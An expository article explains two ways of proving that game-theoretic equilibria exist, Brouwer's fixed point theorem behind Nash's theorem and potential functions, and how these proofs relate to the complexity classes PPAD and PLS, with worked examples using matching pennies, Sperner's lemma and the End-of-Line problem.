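# Two proofs that equilibria exist: Brouwer's fixed point theorem (PPAD) and potential functions (PLS)

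## What does it mean to prove that an equilibrium exists without a fast way to find one?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several people each make a choice and each person's outcome depends on everyone's choices. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a choice for every player such that nobody gains by changing theirs alone. Mathematicians have two main ways of proving that a game has one. The older way uses Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a result from topology, and works for every game with finitely many players and options. The newer way uses a quantity that goes up whenever any player makes a profitable change, so it works only for games that have such a quantity. Neither proof gives a fast method for finding the equilibrium. Since the late 1980s computer scientists have studied how hard it is to find one, and the difficulty seems to depend on which proof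 one starts from.

### Games, profiles and equilibria

A finite game has finitely many players, a finite list of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) gives the definitions still in use. A pure strategy is a single action. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and players draw their actions independently. A profile assigns one strategy to each player. When a profile includes mixed strategies, "payoff" means the average payoff over the random draws.

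Two small games will do for most purposes. In matching pennies, each of two players lays down a coin. The row player wins 1 from the column player if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. (In each cell the row player's payoff comes first.)

| | heads | tails |
|---|---|---|
| **heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In the coordination game, both players want to choose the same letter, and both prefer A:

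| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a profile at which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. It is pure if every strategy in it is pure. Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, because at each of the four pure profiles the loser would do better by switching to the other side of the coin. But if the row player plays heads and tails with equal probability, both earn the column player 0 on average, so the column player has no reason to change. The same holds with the roles exchanged, so even mixing by both players is an equilibrium, and it is the only one. If the row player played heads more often than tails, the column player's best reply would be to always play tails, and the row player would then do better by never playing heads.

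The coordination game has three equilibria: (A, A), (B, B), and a mixed one in which each player chooses A with probability 1/3. Against an opponent who does this, A earns an average of 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 and B earns 1 × 2/3 = 2/3, so neither player can gain by changing strategy. Both players earn less in the mixed equilibrium than in either pure one.

These calculations use a criterion from Nash's paper. A profile is an equilibrium if and only if every action that a player uses with positive probability is a best reply to the other players' strategies. A proposed equilibrium is therefore easy to check by computing what each action would earn against those strategies and seeing whether any player uses an action that earns less than another they could take.

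An ε-Nash equilibrium is a profile at which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. If the row player in matching pennies chooses heads 51% of the time and the column player mixes evenly, the column player could gain 0.02 by always choosing tails, and the row player could gain nothing, so the profile is a 0.02-Nash equilibrium. A computer that writes its answers as fractions can only approximate the equilibria of some games. Nash worked through a simplified poker game for three players whose only equilibrium has the first player bet on a high card with probability (21 − √321)/10, about 0.308, which is irrational. Two-player games with whole-number payoffs always have an equilibrium whose probabilities are all fractions.

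### The two theorems

Nash's theorem is that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, possibly a mixed one.

Every finite game with a potential function has a pure Nash equilibrium. A potential function is a single function of all the players' strategies that rises whenever any player makes an improving move, which is a change to that player's own strategy that raises their payoff. Robert Rosenthal proved the theorem for games in which players share resources such as roads, in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria* (1973). Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined potential games in general in 1996.

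In the coordination game, the payoff that both players receive is a potential function. Matching pennies has no potential function. From (heads, heads), the column player gains by switching to tails, then the row player gains by switching to tails, then the column player gains by switching back to heads, and finally the row player gains by switching back to heads. A potential function would have to increase with each of these four moves, but they return the game to its starting point, where the function must have its original value.

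Nash's theorem covers more games, but the theorem on potential games guarantees a pure equilibrium in the games it covers. Nash's theorem alone does not rule out that the coordination game's only equilibrium is the mixed one.

### What a patient searcher can do

Mathematicians often call proofs like these non-constructive, a word that in its strict sense belongs to a dispute about what existence means. L. E. J. Brouwer published the fixed point theorem in 1911 and later cast doubt on it. As an intuitionist, he held that there is no ground for believing in an object that nobody can find. (Allyn Jackson tells the story in an essay for the magazine Inference.) His objection has little force against finite games, where one can always search for an equilibrium.

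A two-player game with 50 actions for each player has a payoff table of only 2,500 cells. One way to find an equilibrium is to guess each player's support, the set of actions the player uses with positive probability, and then look for probabilities under which all the actions in a support earn the same and no other action earns more. These conditions are linear equations and inequalities, and *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) points out that fast linear programming algorithms can solve them. By Nash's theorem, at least one pair of supports must work, so trying every pair will find an equilibrium. But there are (2⁵⁰ − 1)² pairs, about 10³⁰, and at a billion pairs a second the search could take forty trillion years.

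A cleverer search, the algorithm lrsNash, finds every equilibrium of a two-player game by going through the corners of a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Its running time is still exponential, and *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* (2026) shows that for two-player games in general no method can find all the equilibria faster. That result does not settle how long it takes to find just one.

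With three or more players, fixing the supports no longer makes the equations linear. An algorithm can still test every point of a fine grid over the mixed profiles. Payoffs change continuously with the probabilities, so if the grid is fine enough, some point near a true equilibrium will be an ε-Nash equilibrium.

Given the full payoff table, we can find a pure equilibrium by checking every cell, which is fast relative to the size of the table. But potential games often have many players, and a game with 100 players and two actions each has 2¹⁰⁰ pure profiles, about 10³⁰, too many to list. Such games are instead described by a short rule, such as a formula for how each road's delay depends on the number of drivers on it, and checking every profile takes an enormous number of steps relative to the length of that rule.

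"Inefficient" is therefore a better word than "non-constructive", and Papadimitriou (1994) uses it in the title *On the Complexity of the Parity Argument and Other Inefficient Proofs of Existence*. Computer scientists call an algorithm fast, or polynomial-time, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Trying 2ⁿ possibilities for an input of length n is far too slow to qualify.

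### Search problems that always have a solution

The usual way to argue that a problem has no fast algorithm is to show that it is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. A setting that works is the proof. P is the class of questions that fast algorithms can answer. The great majority of computer scientists believe that NP contains questions outside P, though no one has proved it.

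Equilibria do not fit this scheme, because the answer to "Does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes, by Nash's theorem. The answer can be no if we ask for more, such as an equilibrium that gives both players a payoff of at least c. The coordination game has such an equilibrium if c is 2 but not if c is 3. Questions of this kind are NP-complete, as Goldberg notes, but they are hard because the answer might be no, which cannot happen when any equilibrium will do.

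Megiddo and Papadimitriou (1991), in *On total functions, existence theorems and computational complexity*, began the systematic study of total search problems. In these problems, every input has a solution of length at most polynomial in the length of the input, and a polynomial-time algorithm can check whether a proposed solution is right. The class of all such problems is TFNP. Factoring is in TFNP because every whole number has a prime factorisation, and one can check a proposed factorisation by testing the factors for primality and multiplying them. Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is also in TFNP, because Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists and Nash's criterion provides a way to check one. (With more players, the problem asks for an ε-Nash equilibrium, and ε is part of the input.) A shortest tour through a set of cities also always exists, but nobody has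 a fast way to check that a given tour is the shortest, so as far as anyone can tell that problem lies outside TFNP.

We compare such problems using reductions. Problem X reduces to problem Y if one polynomial-time translation, f, turns any instance of X into an instance of Y, and another, g, turns any solution of that instance back into a solution of the original. For example, matching pennies is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player wins the other loses. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, shows how to write any such game as a pair of linear programs. If the row player chooses heads with probability p, their average payoff is 2p − 1 against heads and 1 − 2p against tails. The row player's program maximizes v subject to v ≤ 2p − 1 and v ≤ 1 − 2p, and its solution is p = 1/2 and v = 0. Here f produces the two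 programs and g extracts the strategies from their solutions. Since linear programs can be solved quickly, so can two-player zero-sum games.

If X reduces to Y and X has no fast algorithm, then Y has none either. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it.

Finding an equilibrium is almost certainly not as hard as satisfiability, by an argument of Nimrod Megiddo's. If satisfiability reduced to finding an equilibrium, a fast function f would turn each formula into a game, and a fast function g would turn any equilibrium of that game into either a setting that makes the formula true or the verdict that there is none. Every game has an equilibrium, so the game for an unsatisfiable formula would have one too. That equilibrium would be a short proof that the formula is unsatisfiable, since anyone could check it and apply g to get the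 verdict. Every "no" answer to satisfiability would then have a proof that is easy to check, and because satisfiability is NP-complete, so would every "no" answer to a question in NP. This would mean that NP = coNP, where coNP is the class of questions whose "no" answers have such proofs. Complexity theorists think that is nearly as unlikely as P = NP. The same argument applies to every total search problem.

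Total problems could still all be easy. Papadimitriou observed that factoring would then be easy too, as would every yes-or-no question for which both answers have short proofs, and few people expect that. The problems in TFNP appear to lie somewhere between easy and NP-hard, and evidence that a particular one is hard has to come from comparing it with other total problems.

### Sorting problems by how one proves that a solution exists

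Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2018), in *Towards a unified complexity theory of total functions*, report a strong belief that TFNP has no complete problem. The difficulty is that a problem belongs to TFNP only if every one of its infinitely many inputs has a solution, and no algorithm can decide from a solution-checking program whether this is true. The limit on running time is easy to enforce, because we can add a clock that stops any program when its time runs out. But nobody knows how to list all the total problems and no others, and we would normally build a complete problem from such a list.

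Papadimitriou got around this by classifying problems by the proofs that their solutions exist. Every problem in TFNP has some mathematical reason why its solutions exist, and many of these reasons rest on one of a few simple lemmas about finite graphs (nodes joined by edges or arrows). In an interview for Communications of the ACM, he said that when you follow such a proof step by step, the steps of hard mathematics turn into fast algorithms, and the step that doesn't is "sometimes mathematically the easiest step, a trivial combinatorial argument".

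The trivial step is the slow one because the graph is so large. Goldberg illustrates this with a maze on a grid of 2ⁿ by 2ⁿ squares that has a single entrance. A small circuit defines the maze by taking the positions of two neighbouring squares and returning whether there is a wall between them. The maze must have a fork or a dead end. If it has no forks, it is a single corridor from the entrance, and that corridor has to stop because the maze is finite and has no other way out. Anyone can check a proposed fork or dead end with a few queries to the circuit. But for n = 50 there are about 10³⁰ squares, and the obvious ways to find a fork or dead end are to try squares in turn or to walk from the entrance and hope the corridor is short.

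The same device describes any graph whose nodes have names of n binary digits. A short program takes a node's name and returns the names of its neighbours, and this program is the only input to the search problem. It makes a node's neighbours easy to find, but not the overall shape of the graph.

This also removes the obstacle to completeness. With suitable conventions for reading a program's output, every program describes a finite graph of the right type. The lemma holds for every such graph, so every input has a solution and nobody needs to check that one exists. Finding the node, given the program, is therefore a total search problem, and we can define a class as all the search problems that reduce to it.

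Two such lemmas matter for equilibria. Nash's theorem comes down to the parity lemma that if a finite directed graph has an unbalanced node, one with different numbers of incoming and outgoing arrows, then it has another. This lemma defines the class PPAD. The theorem on potential games comes down to the lemma that every finite directed graph without cycles has a sink, a node with no outgoing arrows. This lemma defines the class PLS.

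Goldberg and Papadimitriou count five well-studied classes of this type, and some total problems don't fit neatly into them. Factoring, for example, reduces to two of the five only with the help of randomness. They also noticed that all five lemmas are false for infinite graphs. A single endless line of arrows, 0 → 1 → 2 → 3 and so on, breaks both of the lemmas above, since it has one unbalanced node and no sink. A lemma of this form has to fail for infinite structures if its search problem is to be hard. Otherwise, by a theorem Jacques Herbrand proved in 1930, a fixed number of candidates would always include a solution, and trying them all would take only polynomial time.

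## How does Brouwer's fixed point theorem give every finite game an equilibrium?

A fixed point of a function f is an input x for which f(x) = x. Nash defined a function that maps each mixed profile of a finite game to a mixed profile, and whose fixed points are exactly the game's equilibria. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that this function has a fixed point, so the game has an equilibrium.

### Brouwer's theorem and its conditions

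Let C be a non-empty set of points in a finite-dimensional space, and let f be a function that sends every point of C to a point of C. By Brouwer's theorem, f has a fixed point if C is convex and compact and f is continuous. A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. It is compact if it is bounded (it fits inside some ball) and closed (it includes its boundary). A continuous function has no jumps.

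If C is the interval from 0 to 1, the proof is short. At x = 0 the difference f(x) − x is at least 0, because f(0) can't be negative. At x = 1 it is at most 0, because f(1) can't be more than 1. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal 0 somewhere in the interval, and that x is a fixed point. In two dimensions f(x) − x is a vector, which can turn to point the opposite way without ever being 0, so the general proof needs another idea, usually Sperner's lemma about coloured triangles.

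The theorem fails if we drop any of its conditions. Without continuity, a function f on the interval from 0 to 1 can equal 1 when x is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Only 0 and 1 could be fixed points, because f takes no other values, and f swaps them. Without convexity, we can rotate a circle (the curve without its inside) by 90 degrees. The circle is compact and the rotation is continuous, but every point moves. If we fill in the circle to make a disc, the centre stays where it is.

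A set can fail to be compact because it is not closed or because it is not bounded, and in either case a continuous map from the set to itself may have no fixed point. The interval of numbers strictly between 0 and 1 is not closed. Halving maps this interval into itself but moves every number towards 0, the only fixed point, which lies outside the interval. The real line is closed but not bounded, and adding 1 to every number leaves none of them in place.

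### Why the proof needs mixed strategies

Matching pennies has only four pure profiles, which are isolated points. The function that sends each profile to the next one in the cycle of improving moves has no fixed point, which is consistent with the game having no pure equilibrium.

Mixed strategies fill the gaps between pure ones. If the row player chooses heads with probability p and the column player with probability q, a profile is a point (p, q) in a square whose corners are the pure profiles. The even mix of heads and tails is a strategy halfway between "always heads" and "always tails". The mixed strategies of a player with three actions form a triangle, and those of a player with four form a tetrahedron. Combining these shapes for all the players gives what Nash calls a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces that may have many dimensions. It is compact, and payoffs vary continuously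 over it because an average payoff is a sum of payoffs multiplied by probabilities.

Nash's theorem assumes a finite game so that the set of mixed strategies is compact, as Brouwer's theorem requires. Suppose two players each name a whole number, and whoever names the larger one wins 1 from the other. Against any strategy, mixed or pure, a player can win with probability as close to 1 as they like by naming a large enough number. In an equilibrium, both players would therefore have to win with probability 1, which is impossible, so this game has no equilibrium.

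### Nash's map

We still need a continuous function on this polytope. Sending every profile to the players' best replies, a candidate that appears in the University of Edinburgh lecture slides *A proof of Nash's Theorem*, can give a discontinuous function. The discontinuous function in the example above is the column player's best reply in matching pennies, which drops from always heads to never heads as the row player's probability of heads passes 1/2.

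In 1951 Nash replaced the jump with a partial adjustment. Take a profile and one of its players, and let x(a) be the probability with which this player uses action a. For each action, work out what the player would earn by always choosing it while everyone else's strategy stays the same, and subtract what the player earns now. Let g(a) be this difference if it is positive and 0 if it isn't. Let G be the sum of the player's g(a) over all their actions. The player's new strategy is

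new x(a) = (x(a) + g(a)) / (1 + G).

The map adjusts every player's strategy at once. *Dynamics of the Nash Map* (Becker, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2007) calls it a "better response" map because it adds weight to every action that would earn more than the player's current payoff, not only to the best action.

The new numbers are never negative, and they add up to 1 because the numerators add up to 1 + G, which is the denominator. So the map sends mixed profiles to mixed profiles. It is continuous because the payoffs are continuous, taking the positive part of a number creates no jump, and the denominator is never less than 1. By Brouwer's theorem, the map has a fixed point.

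It remains to show that the fixed points are exactly the equilibria. At an equilibrium, no action earns a player more than they already earn, so every g(a) is 0 and the formula returns x(a). Every equilibrium is therefore a fixed point.

For the other half, suppose that the map leaves a profile unchanged. Then x(a) = (x(a) + g(a)) / (1 + G) for every action a of every player. Multiplying both sides by 1 + G and cancelling x(a) gives

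g(a) = G × x(a).

A player's current payoff is a weighted average of what the actions they play with positive probability would earn, so at least one of those actions, c, earns no more than the current payoff. Then g(c) = 0, and therefore G × x(c) = 0. Since x(c) is positive, G must be 0, so no action earns the player more than they earn now. No mixture does either, because a mixture earns an average of what its actions earn. The same holds for every player, so the profile is an equilibrium.

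The step with action c is needed because the equation g(a) = G × x(a) does not by itself rule out positive gains. It would also hold if the actions in use had positive gains in exact proportion to their probabilities, because dividing by 1 + G would then cancel the change. But then every action in use would earn more than the average of the actions in use, which is impossible.

Brouwer's theorem shows that a fixed point exists but does not single out any particular one. In the coordination game, the map's fixed points are the two pure equilibria and the mixed one, and the proof does not distinguish among them.

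### The map at work in matching pennies

In matching pennies, suppose the row player plays heads with probability p = 1/2 and the column player plays heads with probability q = 3/4. The row player earns 0 on average, while heads would earn 2q − 1 = 1/2 and tails would earn 1 − 2q = −1/2. So the gain from heads is 1/2, the gain from tails is 0, and the new probability of heads is (1/2 + 1/2) / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3. The column player can't gain anything against an even mix, so q stays at 3/4.

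At (2/3, 3/4) the row player earns 1/6 on average. Always choosing heads would still earn 1/2, a gain of 1/3, so p rises to (2/3 + 1/3) / (4/3) = 3/4. The column player loses 1/6 on average and would win 1/3 by always choosing tails, a gain of 1/2, so q falls to (3/4) / (3/2) = 1/2.

After eight steps the profile is back where it started:

| Step | Row's probability of heads | Column's probability of heads | Sum of both players' gains |
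|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 5/6 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5/6 |
| 6 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 7 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 8 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

The profile circles the equilibrium at (1/2, 1/2) and never reaches it. Each player shifts towards the action that would have given a higher payoff, but both shift at the same moment, so each responds to a strategy the other has just changed. Hofbauer reports in *Game Dynamics* that other starting points can also end up on an eight-step cycle, crediting the result to Becker and colleagues. The proof still holds because it only requires the map to have a fixed point, not that applying the map repeatedly leads there.

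In this example, the proof works even though the two players' interests are completely opposed. It doesn't rely on any quantity that improves from step to step. The sum of the gains, which is 0 only at an equilibrium, alternates between 1/2 and 5/6. No other function of the profile could rise at every step either, for the same reason that matching pennies has no potential function.

### The 1950 proof

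A year before publishing this map, Nash proved the theorem in about a page in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), working directly with best replies. One profile "counters" a second if each strategy in the first is a best reply to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a profile that counters itself.

A player may have several best replies, so this rule assigns a set of profiles to each profile. Ordinary fixed point theorems don't apply to such a rule, but one that Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1941 does. Suppose that a rule assigns to each point of a compact convex set a non-empty convex subset of that set, and that the rule has a closed graph. This means that if points P₁, P₂, … approach P, and points Q₁, Q₂, … chosen from their assigned sets approach Q, then Q belongs to the set assigned to P. Under these conditions, some point belongs to its own assigned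 set.

Best replies meet these conditions. Every player has at least one best reply, because the list of actions is finite. Any mixture of two best replies is another best reply, so the sets are convex. The graph is closed because payoffs are continuous, so if a sequence of profiles and a sequence of best replies to them both converge, the limit of the replies is a best reply to the limit of the profiles. In matching pennies, the row player's best reply is p = 0 when q is below 1/2, p = 1 when q is above 1/2, and every p from 0 to 1 when q = 1/2. The interval at q = 1/2 fills the jump from 0 to 1 that ruled out an ordinary function.

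In the proof that uses countering profiles, a fixed point is a profile that counters itself, which is an equilibrium by definition. But this proof needs a more advanced theorem, which Kakutani derived from Brouwer's. Nash credited David Gale with suggesting Kakutani's theorem, but in 1951 he described the proof from Brouwer's theorem as "a considerable improvement over that earlier version". The Brouwer proof needs only an ordinary function, and anyone can calculate that function's value at any profile.

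Nash also used the map to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium that all the game's symmetries leave unchanged. A symmetry is a relabeling of players or actions that doesn't change the game. Suppose that two players each choose A or B, and each earns 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Swapping the players is a symmetry that turns the pure equilibrium (A, B) into the other pure equilibrium, (B, A). The symmetric equilibrium is the one in which both players choose each letter with probability 1/2. In any finite game, the profiles that all symmetries leave unchanged form a convex and compact set. The map depends only on the payoffs and the current probabilities, so it never takes a profile out of this set, and Brouwer's theorem applies inside it.

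### Irrational equilibria

The equilibrium that Brouwer's theorem guarantees can have irrational probabilities, as it does in Nash's three-player poker game. Two-player games with whole-number payoffs always have an equilibrium with rational probabilities, because the equilibrium conditions are linear once the supports are fixed, and linear equations with whole-number coefficients have rational solutions. With three players, an action's expected payoff depends on products of the other two players' probabilities, and solving the resulting equations can produce square roots.

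The poker game has no exact equilibrium whose probabilities are all fractions. Daskalakis (2023), in *Topics in Multiagent Learning*, gives this as the reason the search problem is to find an ε-Nash equilibrium instead. Rounding the probabilities of an exact equilibrium finely enough always produces an ε-Nash equilibrium. A two-player game always has an exact equilibrium in fractions short enough to write down, so the search problem for two players can be to find an exact equilibrium.

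An ε-Nash equilibrium can be far from every exact one. Suppose action A gives a player a payoff of 1 and action B gives 0.99, whatever the others do. If the player always chooses B, they could gain only 0.01 by switching, but in every exact equilibrium they always choose A. Etessami and Yannakakis (2007), in *On the complexity of Nash Equilibria and other Fixed Points*, studied the more demanding problem of getting close to an exact equilibrium when there are three or more players.

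The class FIXP contains the problems that reduce to finding a fixed point of a function built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum, and Nash's map is such a function. A survey by Yannakakis (2008) gives finding a mixed equilibrium as the standard complete problem for FIXP when the game has three or more players, and for PPAD when it has two.

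## What parity argument lies inside Brouwer's theorem, and how does it define PPAD?

In two dimensions, the usual proof of Brouwer's theorem covers the region with a grid, gives each grid point one of three colours according to where the function moves it, and follows a path through the grid. The path must end, and wherever it ends there is a point that the function barely moves. It must end because of a fact about finite graphs that doesn't involve continuity, and Papadimitriou based the class PPAD on this fact.

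### Sperner's lemma

Suppose a large triangle with corners coloured 0, 1 and 2 is divided into small triangles that fit together edge to edge. Each remaining corner of the small triangles also gets one of these colours. A corner on a side of the large triangle must take the colour of one of that side's two ends, and a corner inside may take any of the three. Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 that at least one small triangle then has corners of all three colours.

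The example below has ten points. The letter names the point and the digit is its colour. Joining each point to its neighbours gives nine small triangles.

```
         a2
      b2    c1
   d0    e0    f1
g0    h0    i1    j1
```

An edge is a door if one end has colour 0 and the other has colour 1. The only door on the outside of the large triangle is hi. A walk that enters through it from below reaches the triangle ehi. The corners of ehi have colours 0, 0 and 1, so it has exactly one other door, ei, which leads to efi. The corners of efi have colours 0, 1 and 1, and its other door, ef, leads to cef. The other door of cef is ce, which leads to bce. The corners of bce have colours 2, 1 and 0, so it has no second door, and the walk stops in this three-coloured triangle.

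The same thing happens in every legal colouring with one outside door. A small triangle with all three colours has one door. A triangle with colours 0 and 1 but not 2 has two, because two of its corners must match. All other triangles have none. So whenever the walk enters a triangle that isn't three-coloured, it can leave by exactly one other door.

The walk can't visit a triangle twice. Suppose it did, and let T be the first triangle it returned to. The walk used both of T's doors on its first visit, so it would have to come back through one of them, from a triangle next to T on the walk. But then it would have returned to that triangle before it returned to T. The walk can't leave the large triangle either. The only outside door is the one it came in by, so to leave, it would first have to return to the triangle behind that door. There are finitely many small triangles, so the walk must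 stop, and it can only stop in a three-coloured one.

The colours along the bottom side start at 0 and end at 1, so the side has an odd number of doors. There may be several, and a walk that enters by one might leave by another. Papadimitriou and Goldberg both avoid this by adding triangles below the bottom side, each joining the corner of colour 1 to two neighbouring points on that side. These triangles contain only the colours 0 and 1, so none is three-coloured, and they leave a single door on the outside, between the two bottom corners.

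The lemma also covers triangles that the walk never reaches. If the colour of f changes from 1 to 2, the edge ef is no longer a door, so the walk stops in efi, which is now three-coloured. The rest of the old route, from cef to bce, becomes a separate line with a three-coloured triangle at each end, so the number of three-coloured triangles rises from one to three. This number is always odd because every line has two ends, and all of these ends are three-coloured triangles except one, the entrance from outside.

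### From colours to a fixed point

We only need to prove Brouwer's theorem for a triangle, because a disc, a square or any other compact convex region of the plane can be continuously deformed into one. We describe each point of the triangle by three nonnegative coordinates, numbered 0, 1 and 2, that add up to 1. The corners are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

Let f be a continuous function from the triangle to itself, and divide the triangle into smaller ones. If f leaves a grid point where it is, we have a fixed point. Otherwise f lowers at least one coordinate of every grid point, because the coordinates add up to 1 both before and after. We colour each grid point with the number of a coordinate that f lowers.

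This colouring obeys Sperner's rule. At the corner (1, 0, 0), only coordinate 0 can decrease, so the corner has colour 0. On the side opposite that corner, coordinate 0 is 0 and can't decrease, so no point there has colour 0. The same holds for the other corners and sides. By Sperner's lemma, some small triangle has all three colours.

Suppose that, in each coordinate, the corners of this triangle differ by at most δ and their images under f differ by at most ε. Let p be the corner of colour 0. At the corner of colour 1, f lowers coordinate 1, so at p it raises coordinate 1 by less than ε + δ, if at all. The corner of colour 2 gives the same bound for coordinate 2. The three changes at p add up to 0, so coordinate 0 falls by less than 2(ε + δ). The function therefore barely moves p, and we can make ε and δ as small as we like by refining the grid.

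Farina (2024) colours a square in a similar way in *PPAD-completeness of Nash equilibria (Part I)* and draws the result for Nash's map in three games, including a penalty kick with the structure of matching pennies. In matching pennies, let p and q be the two players' probabilities of heads. A profile gets colour 1 if Nash's map lowers p, 2 if it lowers q but not p, and 0 if it raises both. (Profiles on the edges of the square, where a probability can't move any further, need a separate convention.) Colour 1 fills the lower half of the square, where q is below 1/2, colour 2 fills the upper right quarter, and colour 0 fills the upper left. The three regions meet only at (1/2, 1/2), the game's equilibrium.

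The argument so far is combinatorial and yields only approximate fixed points. To get an exact one, we take a limit, choosing a three-coloured triangle in each of a sequence of finer and finer grids. These triangles may not converge, for instance because they jump between the neighbourhoods of different fixed points. But the large triangle is compact, so some subsequence of them closes in on a single point x. Along this subsequence, the distance that f moves the points tends to 0, and f is continuous, so f(x) = x.

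The two steps also differ in logical strength. *Constructive equivalence between Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and weak König's lemma* (2026) proves the approximate theorem constructively from Sperner's lemma. The exact theorem is equivalent to weak König's lemma, which states that every infinite tree with at most two branches at each node contains an infinite path. The lemma gives no procedure for choosing the right branch at each node. The approximate theorem is the one that matters for search problems, because a computer has to stop refining the grid at some point.

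Games with more players or actions have more dimensions. Tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional analogues replace the small triangles, and the number of colours is always one more than the number of dimensions. In Papadimitriou's version of the proof, the path starts at a fully coloured piece of one face, which exists by the lemma for one dimension lower.

### What the direction adds

When the walk in the example goes up through the door hi, the end with colour 0 is on its left, and the same is true at every later door. To see why, suppose the walk enters a triangle with 0 on its left, 1 on its right and the third corner straight ahead. If the third corner has colour 0, the next door is on the right, and the walk goes through it with the third corner on its left. If the third corner has colour 1, the next door is on the left, and the walk goes through it with the original 0 still on its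 left.

We can therefore draw an arrow through every door, with 0 on its left, without knowing where the walk started. In the middle of a line, a single triangle is enough to tell which of its two doors leads forward. The arrows also show where lines begin and end. In the recoloured example, lines end in efi and bce, where the colours 0, 1, 2 run anticlockwise around the triangle, and a line begins in cef, where they run clockwise.

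The existence proof still works if we ignore the arrows. In any finite undirected graph, the number of nodes with an odd number of edges is even, because each edge has two ends and so adds 2 to the sum of the nodes' edge counts. A graph with one such node must therefore have another. The class PPA (for "polynomial parity argument") contains the search problems whose solutions exist for this reason. The D in PPAD stands for "directed". Every problem in PPAD is also in PPA, since we can ignore the arrows.

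Some problems in PPA have no obvious arrows. Consider a network in which every node has three edges, and a round tour that visits each node exactly once. By Smith's theorem, there is always a second such tour through any given edge of the first. To find it, remove that edge, which leaves a path from one of its ends, x, to the other, y. Keep x fixed and add one of the unused edges at the free end of the path. This creates a loop, so delete the edge that came just after the newly reached node on the old path. The result is a new path through every node. Each path has two neighbours, one for each unused edge at its free end, except that paths ending at y have only one. Those paths are the tours with the edge from x to y removed, so the walk from the first tour must end at another. Papadimitriou points out that someone placed in the middle of this walk cannot tell which direction is forward.

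Geometry can also remove the direction. A Möbius band is a strip with its ends joined after a half twist. A clockwise arrow carried once around the band comes back anticlockwise, so "0 on the left" has no consistent meaning. Deng, Feng and colleagues proved in *Understanding PPA-Completeness* (2015) that finding a three-coloured triangle on a Möbius band is PPA-complete. On a flat triangle, the same task is in PPAD.

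*TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (2026) describes proofs for PPA as counting modulo 2 and proofs for PPAD as counting whole numbers with signs. The recoloured example has three triangles with all three colours, and the undirected argument shows only that this number is odd. Counting +1 for each triangle where a line ends and −1 for each where one begins gives 2 − 1 = 1. This total is 1 for every legal colouring with a single outside door that the walk enters with 0 on its left. Equilibria have signs of the same kind.

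### End-of-Line and the class PPAD

End-of-Line is the search problem left when we remove the colours and the geometry from Sperner's lemma. Its graph has 2ⁿ nodes, and its input is a pair of programs, S for "successor" and P for "predecessor", which each take the name of a node and return the name of a node. An arrow runs from v to w exactly when S sends v to w and P sends w back to v. Because both programs must agree on an arrow, each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, whatever the programs compute. The graph therefore consists of lines, cycles and isolated nodes.

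One node, s, is the known start. It satisfies P(s) = s and S(s) ≠ s, so no arrow points to it. A solution is any node v such that

- P(S(v)) ≠ v, which makes v an end, or
- S(P(v)) ≠ v and v ≠ s, which makes v a beginning other than the known one.

A solution always exists, because the line from s has to end somewhere. If S and P are inconsistent about the first arrow out of s, then s itself satisfies the first condition.

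*The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the definition with an eight-node graph in which node 1 is the known start and nodes 3, 7 and 8 are the solutions. The programs below give a graph with the same solutions. A node that is its own successor has no arrow out, and a node that is its own predecessor has no arrow in.

| Node v | S(v) | P(v) | Position | Solution? |
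|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | known start | no |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | on a cycle with 4 | no |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | end of the line from 1 | yes |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | on a cycle with 2 | no |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | isolated | no |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | middle of the line from 1 | no |
| 7 | 8 | 7 | beginning of another line | yes |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | end of the line from 7 | yes |

The lines are 1 → 6 → 3 and 7 → 8. If we changed the first program so that S(3) = 2, there would still be no arrow from 3 to 2, because P(2) = 4, so 3 would still be an end.

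Nodes 7 and 8 also count as solutions, although the existence proof guarantees only the end of the line from 1. A few runs of the programs confirm that 8 is an end, whereas nobody knows a general way to confirm that a node lies on the line from 1 other than following the line. *The Complexity of the Path-following Solutions of Two-dimensional Sperner/Brouwer Functions* (2015) notes that accepting any end makes solutions easy to check. Papadimitriou showed that requiring the end of the line from the known start makes the problem as hard as any that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

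PPAD is the class of total search problems that reduce to End-of-Line. Finding a three-coloured triangle is one of them. The input is a program that returns the colour of any grid point, and the nodes are the small triangles. S uses the colours of a triangle's corners to find the door that leads forward, and returns the neighbour across it. P does the same for the door that leads back. The extra triangles below the bottom side provide the known start. Any other beginning or end of a path is a three-coloured triangle, so finding an approximate fixed point is also in PPAD. Finding an ε-Nash equilibrium is in PPAD too, through Nash's map.

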